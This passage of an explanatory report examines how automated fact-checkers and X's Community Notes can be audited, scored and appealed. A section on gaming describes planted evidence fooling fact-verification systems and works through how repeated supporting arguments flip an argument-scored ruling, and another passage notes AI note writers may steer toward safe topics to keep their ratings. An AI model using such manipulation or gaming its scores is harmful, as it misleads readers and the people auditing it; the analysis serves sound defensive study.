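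Hobbs and Hinson could then trace each ruling to the stage that decided it without rerunning any model. Readers A and B settled 5,911 claims by themselves and were right on 98.7%. They outvoted Reader C on 175 claims and were right on 144. Two fixed rules decided another 189. One, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document, rejected 136 claims, 107 of which were actually supported.

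The published counts aren't enough to decide whether to delete the rule, though they seem to favor deleting it. The benchmark has more than three supported statements for every unsupported one, and balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, so each unsupported statement the rule catches affects the score more than a supported statement does. The counts also cover at most 6,275 rulings, about 21% of the total. The paper gives no similar breakdown for the rest, most of which involved Reader C.

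Outsiders can verify the score because the company released its label for every claim and the script that calculates the result. They can't verify the tracing because the company keeps the code, prompts, rules, thresholds and names of the readers secret, and the public files don't include the stored answers. Customers normally get more, including a report with the sources consulted, the passages relied on and any reading that a second reader did not confirm. Someone who is the subject of a ruling but not a customer would depend on the company's goodwill to see that report.

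### Warrants

A record can be complete even when the ruling is unsound. The log for 3 March might accurately show a model reading that nine libraries had closed by September and concluding that fewer than twelve closed all year. Kekatos and colleagues therefore want each system to also publish a warrant, which states what the system established and on what grounds, in enough detail for a second program to check.

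A warrant for the library ruling would define the claim as twelve permanent closures between 1 January and 31 December 2025 and give the evidence as nine closures by 30 September. From this, a checking program could derive that at least nine libraries closed during the year. Since that is compatible with twelve, it would reject a ruling of "false". Once the system added a supplement showing three more closures from October to December, the program could confirm the total of twelve and accept "true".

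Most of the necessary techniques already exist, but mainly in other fields. Of the 121 works that Kekatos and colleagues reviewed, 30 apply a formal method directly to fact-checking or a related problem. Another 57 describe methods that could transfer from other fields, and 34 provide context, such as laws and standards. Direct applications are scarcest among methods that verify the checking system itself, where they account for only four of 38 works.

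The survey also found gaps in how researchers evaluate and combine these methods. Standard benchmarks give a system that proves its answer the same score as one that guesses the same label. GauntletScore's stored evidence, for example, did not raise its score on LLM-AggreFact. Existing guarantees each cover a single component, and Kekatos and colleagues found no way to combine them into a guarantee about a published ruling. In their example, the claim that unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025, current methods could verify the arithmetic, but none in the survey could formally establish which population, period and measure the claim was about.

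These gaps may be smaller than the survey suggests. The team collected papers by following citations from an initial set, so it may have missed relevant work. It also did not measure how consistently its members classified what they found.

A warrant can also mislead. If software mistranslates an English sentence into a formula, for example by taking "in 2025" to mean the council's financial year, the proof may be flawless but apply to a different claim. Kekatos and colleagues call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than none, because it survives scrutiny that a bare label would not. The method does seem to work well where claims have a clear measure and period, as they do in company accounts but seldom do in social media posts. Kekatos and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Hall and colleagues that checks financial claims against company filings. It accepted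 none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

### Records that a user can change

A record or a warrant lets a user find a mistake but not correct it. Freedman and colleagues designed a system in which she can alter the steps behind a ruling and see the ruling change. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim, and can add further arguments for and against those. It then gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1 for its strength before the arguments for and against it are counted. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD combines these scores into a score for the claim, which counts as true if it scores above 0.5.

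The formula moves the claim's own base score towards whichever side is stronger:

- If the attack is stronger, score = base − base × (attack − support).
- If the support is stronger, score = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack).
- If they are equal, the score stays at the base.

Suppose the library claim starts at 0.5. A local newspaper's report of a dozen closures supports it with a strength of 0.6, and the council report attacks it with a strength of 0.8. A user then shows that the council report is outdated, and its strength falls to 0.3.

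| | Support | Attack | Calculation | Score | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) | 0.40 | False |
| After the challenge | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) | 0.65 | True |

The user could overwrite 0.8 with 0.3, or she could add a new argument, "the report stops at September", that attacks the council report. If the new argument had a strength of 0.625, it would have the same effect, since 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.3. Adding an argument is better for later auditors because the original score and the objection both stay in the record.

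With this formula, the same change always has the same effect on the score, whereas arguing with an ordinary chatbot may or may not change its answer. The rest of the system is less predictable, and the user still can't see why the model wrote these arguments or chose these scores.

Freedman and colleagues compared four versions of their system with three ordinary ways of prompting a model, including chain-of-thought, using claims adapted from three sets of questions, one of them medical. Accuracy was comparable, so the reason to use the method is that people can inspect and change its steps. The system didn't search for evidence, and its arguments came from what the model had learnt in training. That would be little help in checking claims about last year's branch closures, so a public fact-checker would need to add retrieval.

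Kekatos and colleagues point to a 2025 framework by Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence for testing a claim with critical questions about the argument behind it. If the argument relies on an official report, for example, one question might be whether the report covers the whole period the claim refers to.

Pavlíček and colleagues' results offer some support for calculating a verdict from its parts. Across the ten models, they found 27 cases like Labor Day, in which a model's verdict contradicted its own assessment of the passages. A rule that derived the verdict from those assessments would have matched the annotators' label in 19 of them. But it would have matched in all 14 cases from three models in the Qwen family and in only 5 of the 13 from the other models. Such a rule can correct a wrong verdict only if the model has judged the evidence correctly.

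### Who sets the strengths

In Freedman and colleagues' system, the language model scores the arguments itself. They argue that people would also disagree about such scores, and that it makes more sense to judge the scores by the accuracy of the final rulings. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but good average accuracy doesn't show that 0.8 was the right strength for the council report.

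When a claim starts at 0.5, the ruling depends only on which side is stronger. The user can therefore flip the ruling by bringing the council report anywhere below 0.6, without lowering it all the way to 0.3.

The claim's own base score can matter even more. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a support of 0.85, an attack of 0.70 and a final score of 0.75. With a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would give the claim only 0.575. To reach 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the arguments added about 0.04 to a claim the system already rated as true.

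The operator could instead set the strengths by published criteria, such as giving a high score to an official count of the whole period and a low score to a partial count. That would be more consistent, but it would build the operator's trust in official sources into every ruling. If users set the strengths, each could get the ruling she wanted, and nobody else would have a reason to accept it. Published criteria seem the best of these options, especially if the operator also states in each ruling how much a strength could change before the result changed. If a ruling read "False, as long as the council report counts for more than 0.6", the post's author would know what she had to dispute.

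The rule for combining evidence involves a similar choice. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if two readers agree on it. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it accepted 82.5% of the supported statements, compared with 79.7% for Reader C alone, but rejected only 77.5% of the unsupported ones, compared with 79.5%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same. A platform would prefer the two-reader rule if it worries most about labelling true posts "false", and Reader C alone if it worries most about missing false posts. Users should be able to find out which rule the operator chose.

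### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Protecting users' privacy is one of the better reasons for operators to withhold records. A complete record includes the user's question and any earlier conversation that influenced the answer. This matters little for a public reply on X, but a question in a private chat could reveal someone's health or politics. The operator could give the full record to the person who asked and publish a version without names or earlier messages. The public version should mark each omission, or an auditor might think the evidence led to a ruling that actually depended on the conversation.

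Trade secrets are harder to deal with. If the company published GauntletScore's prompts and thresholds, a competitor could copy them. But the library post's author mainly needs to know how the system interpreted her claim, what it searched for, which documents it used or dropped, and whether a filter changed the answer. Those entries would reveal little about how to build the product. The system prompt may reveal more, but it may also contain the criteria that decided the ruling. An independent auditor could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, although the public would then have to trust the auditor.

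Gaming is the most serious of the three objections. Kekatos and colleagues cite research in which planted evidence manipulated fact-verification systems, and anyone who knows which sources a system prefers can write pages to match. The obvious weak point of an argument-based system is how it combines supporting arguments. DF-QuAD subtracts each argument's strength from 1, multiplies the results together and subtracts the product from 1. If somebody adds two more supporting arguments with a strength of 0.5 each to the original library case, the combined support rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.9. This exceeds the council report's 0.8, so the claim scores 0.55 and becomes "true", even if both additions only repeat the newspaper story.

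Keeping the rules secret is a weak defence against manipulation. A determined manipulator can submit hundreds of claims and work out the rules from the answers, while someone with a complaint about one ruling can't. GauntletScore counts evidence with a shared origin only once, which is a better defence because it works even if everybody knows about it. An operator may still have good reason to withhold some details, such as how it detects spam. But if it hides all its rules, readers can't find the defects in them. Any reader who saw the rule for reported statements applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" could have told the operator what was wrong.

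## Community Notes: published data and open scoring code

X publishes the code that determines which Community Notes appear, along with the notes and ratings it processes. X invites anyone to audit both, so outsiders can check much more of Community Notes than of Grok. Mohammadi et al. (2026) describe the programme as "entirely open-source", which is true of the scoring code but not of the AI systems that now write a large share of the notes.

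### The public files

The release of 1 October 2026 goes back to 28 January 2021. Wack and Warren report that it contains 3,133,544 notes and 235,338,530 ratings, or about 75 ratings per note. One file holds each note's text and the writer's reasons for calling a post misleading. Another holds contributors' ratings of each note and the reasons they ticked, such as "good sources" or "note not needed". Contributors appear under pseudonyms. A third file, the status history, records when a note became Helpful, the status it needs to appear under a post, and whether it later lost that status.

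If somebody had written a note on the library post, an auditor could look up every rating it received and the time it qualified. But the status file may not list every change. One record, copied in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023; Birdwatch was the programme's original name), has fields only for the note's first, latest and current status. If a note gained and lost Helpful status several times, the record would omit some of the changes in between.

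Deletions leave larger gaps in the data. Twitter's *Download Data*, an older guide to the files, explains that deleted notes and ratings are missing from later releases. The status file keeps a deleted note's dates and statuses, but not its text. In the guide, Twitter committed to daily releases only on a best-effort basis. Indicator, whose dashboard of AI-written notes depends on these releases, reports that they occasionally stop without explanation.

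An auditor can fill many of these gaps by saving every release. The person behind Birdwatch Archive wrote a short script to do this each day, because Twitter seemed close to failure at the time. Anyone who has two releases can compare them to find and read the notes that disappeared in between.

### How a note qualifies

The scoring program doesn't simply count votes. X wants notes that people with different views all find helpful, so the program tries to separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. It records each rating as 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). It then searches for the numbers that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

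predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean is the same for every rating. The rater term is higher for people who find most notes helpful. The rater and the note each have a factor that represents viewpoint. If the two factors have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ, it lowers the prediction. The program infers the factors from who tends to agree with whom, without being given raters' politics, although in practice left-leaning raters usually have negative factors and right-leaning raters positive ones.

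The note term is the approval that remains after the program accounts for generous raters and shared views. A note becomes Helpful when this term passes a threshold, which X's guide has long set at a basic value of 0.40.

Suppose two contributors write notes on the library post, both stating that only nine branches closed. One note is plain and links to the council report. The other also insults the mayor's critics. Each note receives 100 ratings averaging 0.90. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example sets the global mean to 0.3, all rater terms to 0, and every rater's factor to either −1 or +1.

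| | Insulting note | Plain note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with factor +1 | 90, average rating 1.0 | 50, average rating 1.0 |
| Raters with factor −1 | 10, average rating 0 | 50, average rating 0.8 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Passes 0.40? | No | Yes |

The formula reproduces the average rating on each side. For the plain note, the prediction for raters at −1 is 0.3 + 0 + 0.6 + (−1 × 0.1) = 0.8. For the insulting note, it is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0. Another thousand approving raters at +1 wouldn't help the insulting note, because the other side would still reject it. The real program estimates all these numbers together and applies a penalty that pulls them towards zero, so its results are less neat.

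X also runs several versions of this model on different subsets of the ratings, such as those from newer countries or on particular topics, and adds other rules. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) documents a rule that marks a note Not Helpful if raters on both sides dislike it. The rule applies when each side has at least three raters and an average rating of 0.4 or less, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. Under another rule, a note has to pass a higher threshold if an unexpected number of raters mark it "incorrect", and a strong enough signal blocks the note entirely.

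In March 2025, according to the guide, every note also had to wait at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings before it could appear. A second model could extend the delay to 180 minutes if it predicted that the note would soon lose its Helpful status. X recorded a change to that model on 18 March 2025, when the model began to take into account bursts of ratings and the ratings of other notes on the same post. Knowing the date of such a change helps an auditor distinguish its effects from a change in how people rate.

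### Rerunning the scores

Outsiders can repeat the scoring by following the instructions on X's *Open-source code* page. They put the data files in the same folder as the code and run one command, which produces a score and status for every note. X says the results match its own as of the time of the data. The program runs in two stages, and for an exact match the first stage needs data an hour older than the second, though X says the hour makes very little difference.

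Comparing these results with the statuses in X's files is a stronger check than reading the code. X develops the scoring program in a private repository and copies it to the public one with each update, so outsiders can't see directly which code is running. But if X had a secret rule that protected one politician from notes, notes on that politician's posts would pass in the auditor's results and fail in X's, and the mismatches would cluster around that account. If every status matches, the public code produces the same statuses as the private code on that data, even if the code itself differs.

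This check would not detect ratings that X removed before scoring the notes, because both runs would lack them. A contributor could look for her own notes and ratings in the release, but nobody outside X can confirm that all 235 million ratings are genuine and that none are missing.

The files also can't show what a particular reader saw. X has tested a scoring method whose additional notes appeared only to a random group of users, and has shown promising notes to a limited group in the United States before they had many ratings. During such tests, two people could open the same post and only one would see a note.

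Publishing the data may have helped improve the programme. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, used X's data to show that notes appear slowly. In the commenter's interpretation, public criticism of these delays led to a new scoring pilot that X announced in November 2025.

### Notes that confirm a post

A contributor can classify a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". X has changed how it treats "not misleading" notes several times, and Wack and Warren trace the changes through X's documentation.

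Until March 2022, these notes could receive a status. X then stopped assigning them one because raters often marked them unhelpful, saying the post didn't need a note. On 3 October 2022, X revised the rating form and resumed giving them statuses in some circumstances, and on 25 November it did so more broadly. But it still did not give them the Helpful status, which a note needs to appear under a post. According to the documentation, X plans to lift this restriction while it continues to evaluate how well its ranking works and how useful such notes are.

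In the library case, the plain note about nine closures could appear even though it is wrong. A better-informed contributor might find the later supplement, count twelve closures and write a note confirming the post, but X would show that note only to other raters. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and readers saw none of them.

The Birdwatch Archive record seems to contradict this history. On 20 December 2023, a contributor wrote a note saying that a post wasn't misleading and ticked "personal opinion" from the list of "not misleading" reasons. The record lists the note's first status as Helpful, assigned about four hours later. X may have made an exception, or its code may not have matched its documentation. One record can't settle this, and a Helpful status doesn't prove that the note appeared. An auditor could search the full status file for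 similar cases.

### AI note writers

The AI share of notes rose quickly in the first half of 2026. When Indicator launched its dashboard, AI systems were writing about 22.9% of the notes that became Helpful, and Indicator expected the share to reach 50% by December. In May, it reported that eight bots were already writing half of X's notes, a figure that probably counts only Helpful notes, as its earlier ones did. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in the seven months to March 2026, 24 of them active.

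When so few operators write so many notes, one faulty prompt can affect a large part of the programme. Top-performing AI writers can also write notes on images and videos. X automatically attaches these notes to every post with matching media, sometimes thousands of posts.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue that both people and AI should write notes, but that only people should decide which ones to show. Keith Coleman, who led Community Notes at X, was a co-author. AI can draft notes much faster than volunteers, and under this arrangement a bad draft shouldn't reach the public unless raters with different views approve it.

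Still, raters and auditors see little of how an AI writer reached its conclusion. X requires the AI to submit the post's number, a note of up to 280 characters with a source link, a classification of the post, and a yes-or-no answer on whether the source is trustworthy. If it calls the post misleading, it must also give reasons. The required fields don't include the model, prompt or search results. An auditor can therefore read every published rating of an AI-written note and still not know whether the AI overlooked the supplement to the council report.

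Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT are an exception, since they published the code and prompts of the AI note writer they tested in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Their system searched with xAI's Grok-4-fast and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and to draft it. It wrote nothing for 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 6.9% because it lacked evidence. Software then checked each note's length and links, and whether it sounded like opinion.

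From November 2025 to January 2026, the AI system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The AI notes had a lower success rate than the human notes (13.07% against 18.02%), but this doesn't show that people wrote better notes.

X let AI writers draft notes on a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write notes at any time. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI's. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes.

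The scoring penalty adds to this disadvantage, because a note needs many ratings to overcome the penalty. Suppose both sides like a note equally and its term would be 0.55 with unlimited ratings. With a penalty of 10, chosen for this example, its term is 0.55 × n/(n + 10), where n is the number of ratings. With 22 ratings, the term is 0.38 and the note stays hidden, but with 51 it is 0.46 and the note appears. The two percentages also cover different posts, since only 814 of the 1,597 also had a human note.

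Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. This restriction left far fewer ratings, so only 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes passed the threshold, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the full set of ratings, the AI's advantage varied with the raters' political leaning. On the scale from 0 to 1, its notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. X labels AI notes, so some raters may have been reacting to the label. The results also apply to only one carefully built AI writer, and the eight bots that produce half the notes may be better or worse.

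Other operators may have less incentive to take on difficult claims. X restricts AI writers whose notes too rarely earn Helpful status, and notes on divisive subjects seldom satisfy both sides, so an operator who wants to correct election rumours has a reason to write about safer subjects as well. Many local government websites also block automated visitors, so an AI writer may have to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election office has already published.

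### Notes that change after people rate them

On 5 February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When an eligible contributor requests a note on a post, an AI drafts one, and other contributors rate it or suggest improvements. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X as saying that the system reviews this input and "then decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement". X's *Introduction* to Community Notes states that the company doesn't write, rate or moderate notes unless they break its rules. This claim is hard to reconcile with a system on X that drafts notes and chooses between versions.

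An auditor needs every version of such a note to interpret its ratings. Suppose the first version on the library post reads "Only nine libraries closed in 2025", and 40 people rate it helpful. Someone then points out that the council report stops at September, and the AI changes the text to "Nine libraries had closed by September 2025". If the public file kept only the new text, 40 people would seem to have approved a sentence they never saw. An auditor also couldn't tell that the first version was wrong, or how long readers saw it.

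Indicator built its dashboard to count Collaborative Notes too, but found none in the latest data release at the time. It isn't clear whether X now publishes each version of a note with its own ratings. If X doesn't, daily copies of the files could preserve some versions, provided the files include Collaborative Notes, but would miss any version that the AI replaced between releases.

### Posts without notes

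Community Notes leaves many false posts unmarked. On 21 October 2026, NewsGuard reported that the programme had failed to flag 93.1% of the posts NewsGuard had identified as spreading false claims about the 3 November US midterm elections. Only 13 posts carried a note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. Together, these figures imply a sample of about 188 posts. Musk had promoted at least four of the false claims, and no note appeared in any of those cases.

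NewsGuard's summary refers to false claims, but the 13 are posts, so a rumour repeated in ten sampled posts would count ten times. Choosing different rumours or accounts might have changed the percentage, and some posts may have received notes after the count. Because NewsGuard chose only posts it considered false, the study also can't show how often notes wrongly flag true ones. Even so, these limits are unlikely to fully explain such a high miss rate.

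The percentage doesn't show why the notes were missing. Perhaps nobody wrote one, in which case more AI writers might help. Or perhaps people wrote good notes that raters from one side rejected, in which case more AI writers would add to the notes that nobody outside the programme sees. An auditor with NewsGuard's list of posts could use the public files to distinguish these cases. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* describes a tool that already displays proposed notes that haven't qualified.

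In Wack and Warren's sample of 29,294 posts that users had questioned, 24,729 had no note of any kind, so they never reached the rating stage. Contributors had written at least one note on the other 4,565, and 968 of those, about a fifth, had a note on display. These figures aren't a failure rate, because Grok judged many of the posts true, and X can't display a note that confirms a post. Contributors seem to concentrate on popular posts, since the 15.6% of posts with at least one note had 33.6% of all the likes.

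### Why helpful notes can be wrong

The scoring program measures whether raters with different views find a note helpful, and those raters can all be mistaken. In the library example, raters on both sides might open the council report, see nine closures and approve the plain note without noticing that the report ends in September. Their agreement would be a good sign that the note was fair in tone, but the note would still be wrong. Rerunning the scoring would not reveal the error, because an auditor would get the same result.

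Raters consider more than accuracy. Li and Bakker looked at the reasons raters gave for rating a note "not helpful" or only "somewhat helpful". Raters marked AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human ones (24.0% versus 22.6%), but marked AI notes "not needed" much more often (36.6% versus 25.7%). This often happened when the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

An accurate note can also lose its Helpful status. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin injections. The note became Helpful after about three hours. The account behind the post, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about 24 hours later it lost its status. Reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. The public files could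 reveal a burst of negative ratings, but a journalist had to find the Telegram message.

Some evidence suggests that notes are usually accurate. X's introduction reports that professional reviewers rated most notes in its pilot highly for accuracy and rarely agreed that a note was wrong. That evidence comes from X and predates AI writers, so it can't establish how accurate the current mix of human and AI notes is.

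To judge a particular note, an auditor still has to open its source, which can itself be an automated fact-checker. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human-written notes linked to Grok, whose answers often cite no source.

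## Appeals against a ruling

A person who appeals a ruling asks the operator of the automated fact-checker to reconsider it. The woman who wrote the library post has a strong case because she has the library service's list of twelve closures and can show that the council report stops at September, but her success also depends on the appeal procedure.

She first needs to be notified of the ruling, which won't happen if a stranger asked about her post in a private chat. She also needs standing, the right to object, which an operator might limit to the post's author or extend to any reader. The operator then has to accept her grounds, in this case that the evidence was incomplete. The same person or model that made the ruling could also decide the appeal. Filing and answering may have separate time limits. If she wins, the remedy might be a new label or the removal of a penalty, but the correction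 may not reach the people who read "false" in the meantime.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing whether a person affected by a decision can see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. An early attempt by Google to automate part of fact-checking failed nearly every part of this test.

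### Google's Reviewed Claims

In November 2017, Google added a "Reviewed Claims" tab to the information panel that appeared when people searched for certain news publishers. Each entry paired one of the publisher's articles with a fact-check by an outside organisation such as Snopes or PolitiFact. Google didn't disclose that software had chosen many of the pairs.

In *‘Highly Partisan’ and ‘Blatantly Wrong’*, Lurie and Mustafaraj searched for 1,150 sites in January 2018 and found the tab for 59 publishers, with 221 fact-checks in total. Of these fact-checks, 128 (58%) neither mentioned nor linked to the publisher, which strongly suggests that Google used claim matching to attach them.

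One pair involved a Daily Caller story about a lawyer who had donated to Hillary Clinton and then joined Robert Mueller's investigation of Donald Trump. Google attached a Washington Post fact-check of a claim the story hadn't made, that Mueller's team "are all Hillary Clinton supporters". The Post couldn't explain the link and confirmed that its fact-check didn't mention The Daily Caller. Google told the journalism institute Poynter (2018) that bugs in its algorithm had caused the mistaken pairing, which it removed.

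On its help page, Google told publishers to contact the organisation that wrote the fact-check or use a feedback link in the panel. When the technology site Gizmodo asked who reviewed the feedback, Google wouldn't answer. The Daily Caller published an angry article, other publishers took up the story, and within about a week Google suspended the fact-checking feature. Poynter's *Google suspends fact checking feature over quality concerns* reports that The Daily Caller's complaint was part of the reason, along with feedback from other users. Google said it would improve the feature before relaunching it, but gave no date.

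### Which complaints an appeal could settle

Lurie's *Considering Contestability in Automated Fact-Checking Systems* sorts the objections in twelve articles by affected publishers into five kinds. Her undergraduate thesis on the feature gives examples of each.

| Complaint | Example | Could an appeal settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact-check didn't rate the claim false | Snopes had rated a Daily Caller claim a "mixture" | Only if the rules limit the tab to false claims |
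| The article is satire | The Daily Caller called one of its articles "obviously tongue-in-cheek" | Usually, by reading the article |
| The fact-check assesses a different claim | The story about Mueller's team | Often, by comparing the two texts |
| The fact-check concerns a minor detail | The Federalist had named one of Bill Clinton's accusers once, in a long article | Only if the rules define how central a claim must be |
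| The article simply reports facts | The Daily Caller said it had only reported that Mueller hired a donor | Rarely, because the dispute is about what the story implies |

Lurie thought a robust appeals process could have resolved all but the last kind, but that seems optimistic. According to Google's documentation, even a consistently accurate publisher could have the tab, so anyone who appealed because a claim wasn't rated false would have lost. Google had published no rule about minor details, so reviewers would have had to invent their own, and different reviewers might have invented different ones.

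Even a complaint that the fact-check addresses a different claim can be hard to judge. Lurie (2019), in *The Challenges of Algorithmically Assigning Fact-checks*, examined 118 algorithmic matches and considered 21% irrelevant. Three students then judged 30 of the matches and found only 14 relevant. Their agreement was only fair to moderate until they discussed their answers. Paid crowd workers, who judged six matches, were more lenient. The samples are small, but they suggest that the result of an appeal would depend on the reviewer unless the operator published a definition of relevance.

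Most publishers were angrier about what they saw as political bias. Eight of the nine news articles in Lurie's set (the other three items were forum posts) accused Google of it. An appeal about one fact-check can't settle that accusation, because settling it requires comparing how the feature treated different publishers. Lurie and Mustafaraj's list of the 59 sites has 31 on the right, 14 on the left, and 14 that dealt in conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or fake news. There were more right-leaning sites, but the critics were wrong to suggest that Google had spared the left, and the researchers found no evidence that it was targeting conservatives. If Google had published such a list, it would have answered the accusation better than appeals could.

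### Objecting to the match or to the fact-check

Suppose a local newspaper correctly rated as false a claim that 12 libraries closed in 2024, and software attaches that fact-check to the post about 2025. The newspaper has nothing to correct, and it can't detach its article from the post. The post's author has to contact whoever runs the matching software, and she only has to show that the years differ. But if the newspaper had checked the 2025 claim and relied on the September report, the software would have matched the right fact-check to the post, and the error would be in the fact-check itself. She would have to send her list of closures to the newspaper.

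People may object that a fact-check is wrong or that it is about something else. Google sent both kinds of objection to the fact-checkers, while Facebook has divided them between itself and its fact-checking partners. *Contact*, a page by one of those partners, Lead Stories, explains that if a notice reads "The same information was checked in another post", Facebook added it automatically and only Facebook can remove it. An appeal form could ask which objection a person has and then send the appeal to the right place, so that people don't have to work out where it should go.

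Some disputes involve both questions. The Washington Post's fact-check also discussed whether the lawyers' donations threatened the independence of Mueller's investigation, and The Daily Caller's story quoted the politician Newt Gingrich questioning that independence. A reviewer who compared only the headline claims would remove the match, but one who read both articles in full might keep it.

### Lurie's proposals and the question of trust

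Lurie proposed that software that suggests claims to fact-checkers should show which features led it to choose a claim, let users change the weight of each feature with sliders, and give them an easy way to disagree. A fact-checker who covers the environment could then tell the software to favour environmental claims. For claim matching, she wanted people to be able to appeal against an individual match. She based this on a form Google was testing at the time, which let users report a specific part of an information panel.

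Lurie also questioned whom such a system should be accountable to. Earlier work on contestability focused on giving experts a say, but publishers and readers may have more at stake in a published match than fact-checkers do.

A stronger appeals process might reduce trust in fact-checkers. Most people don't seem to know that fact-checkers issue corrections, so they might mainly learn from a prominent appeals page that rulings are often wrong. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues the opposite, that people accept decisions when they can question them and get an impartial review, but its argument is about authority in general.

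No experiment seems to have tested Lurie's question directly. The nearest evidence is *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study in which people checked data-driven articles with an AI tool. One participant stopped using the tool for the rest of the session after one wrong verdict, which fits Lurie's worry. Participants also trusted the AI more when they could see its steps, but neither result involved an appeal.

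A loss of trust can also be justified. The tool matched the researchers' verdict in 44 of 45 cases when the claim was sound, but in only 12 of 29 when it was misleading, so people would have had good reason to stop relying on it to catch misleading claims. A useful experiment would show people a mixture of right and wrong rulings, give half the participants the history of appeals, and measure whether this helps them tell which rulings to trust.

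### Procedures in late 2026

Meta pays outside organisations to check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but no longer in the United States. Users elsewhere have good reason to appeal a bad rating. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2025), posts rated false, altered or partly false may reach fewer people. An account that repeatedly posts false or altered content faces restrictions for 90 days, and pages, groups and websites also lose the ability to advertise and earn money.

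The table compares Meta's procedure with the options for disputing a Community Note or a reply by Grok on X. The steps for Meta come from Instagram's help page as it stood in May 2024, so the deadlines may have changed.

| Part of the appeal | Meta's fact-checks outside the US | Community Notes on X | A wrong public reply by Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Notification in the app | The note appears under the post | The reply appears in the thread |
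| Standing | The person who posted | The post's author | No formal right, but anyone can answer the bot |
| Grounds | The user has corrected the post, or can show with a source that the rating is wrong | The note doesn't give important context | None published |
| Who decides | The fact-checker, or in some cases Meta | Not stated | The same bot |
| Time limit | 7 days to ask; 3 business days as a target for the answer | Not stated | None |
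| Remedy | Meta removes the label, the limit on reach and the strike | Not stated | Possibly a better answer in that thread |
| Reaching earlier readers | Not among the listed remedies | Not stated | No |

Some of Meta's conditions could defeat a good appeal. A user gets one request per rating, and Meta automatically rejects any request not processed within 14 days, so a user can lose because a fact-checker is overworked. If several organisations rated the post, all of them must change their ratings before Meta lifts the penalty. A user who deletes the post loses the appeal and keeps the strike.

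Meta makes mistaken matches less likely than Google did. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025), its software adds notices only to content that is identical or almost identical to a rated post. It generally leaves similar claims alone because a small difference in wording can change whether a claim is true.

The fact-checker that issued a rating usually decides the appeal. For example, the British Medical Journal published a whistleblower's allegations about sites that had run trials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and the fact-checker Lead Stories labelled the article "Missing Context". When the journal objected, Lead Stories stood by the label. The journal then wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Lead Stories replied. The digital rights group EFF argues that Facebook may outsource fact-checking but must run the appeals itself, because its penalties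 restrict what users can say.

Fact-checkers sometimes reverse their rulings. A journalist at the American magazine Reason complained to Facebook and to Science Feedback, another partner, about a "false information" label on his article. Science Feedback reviewed the rating, admitted it was a mistake, and removed it. Both appeals came from professional publications, so we can infer little from them about how an ordinary user would fare.

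Community Notes gives a post's author less help in appealing. X's help page says authors who disagree with a note can request additional review, but doesn't explain what happens next. X's teams can't edit notes, so presumably more contributors rate the note. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page about the programme that replaced fact-checkers in the United States, says authors can also request additional review if they think a note isn't helpful or relevant. More people may soon depend on this option, as an AFP report published by NDTV (2026) says Meta has begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing its fact-checkers, with no date for the change.

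xAI and the other chatbot companies don't appear to have published a procedure for appealing a chatbot's ruling. Arguing with Grok may change its answer only in that thread. X allows notes on any post, so a Community Notes contributor can write one on a public Grok reply, but the note wouldn't stop Grok from giving the same answer elsewhere. Private chats can't receive notes. The library post's author may also have statutory rights, depending on where she lives.

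### Measuring an appeals system

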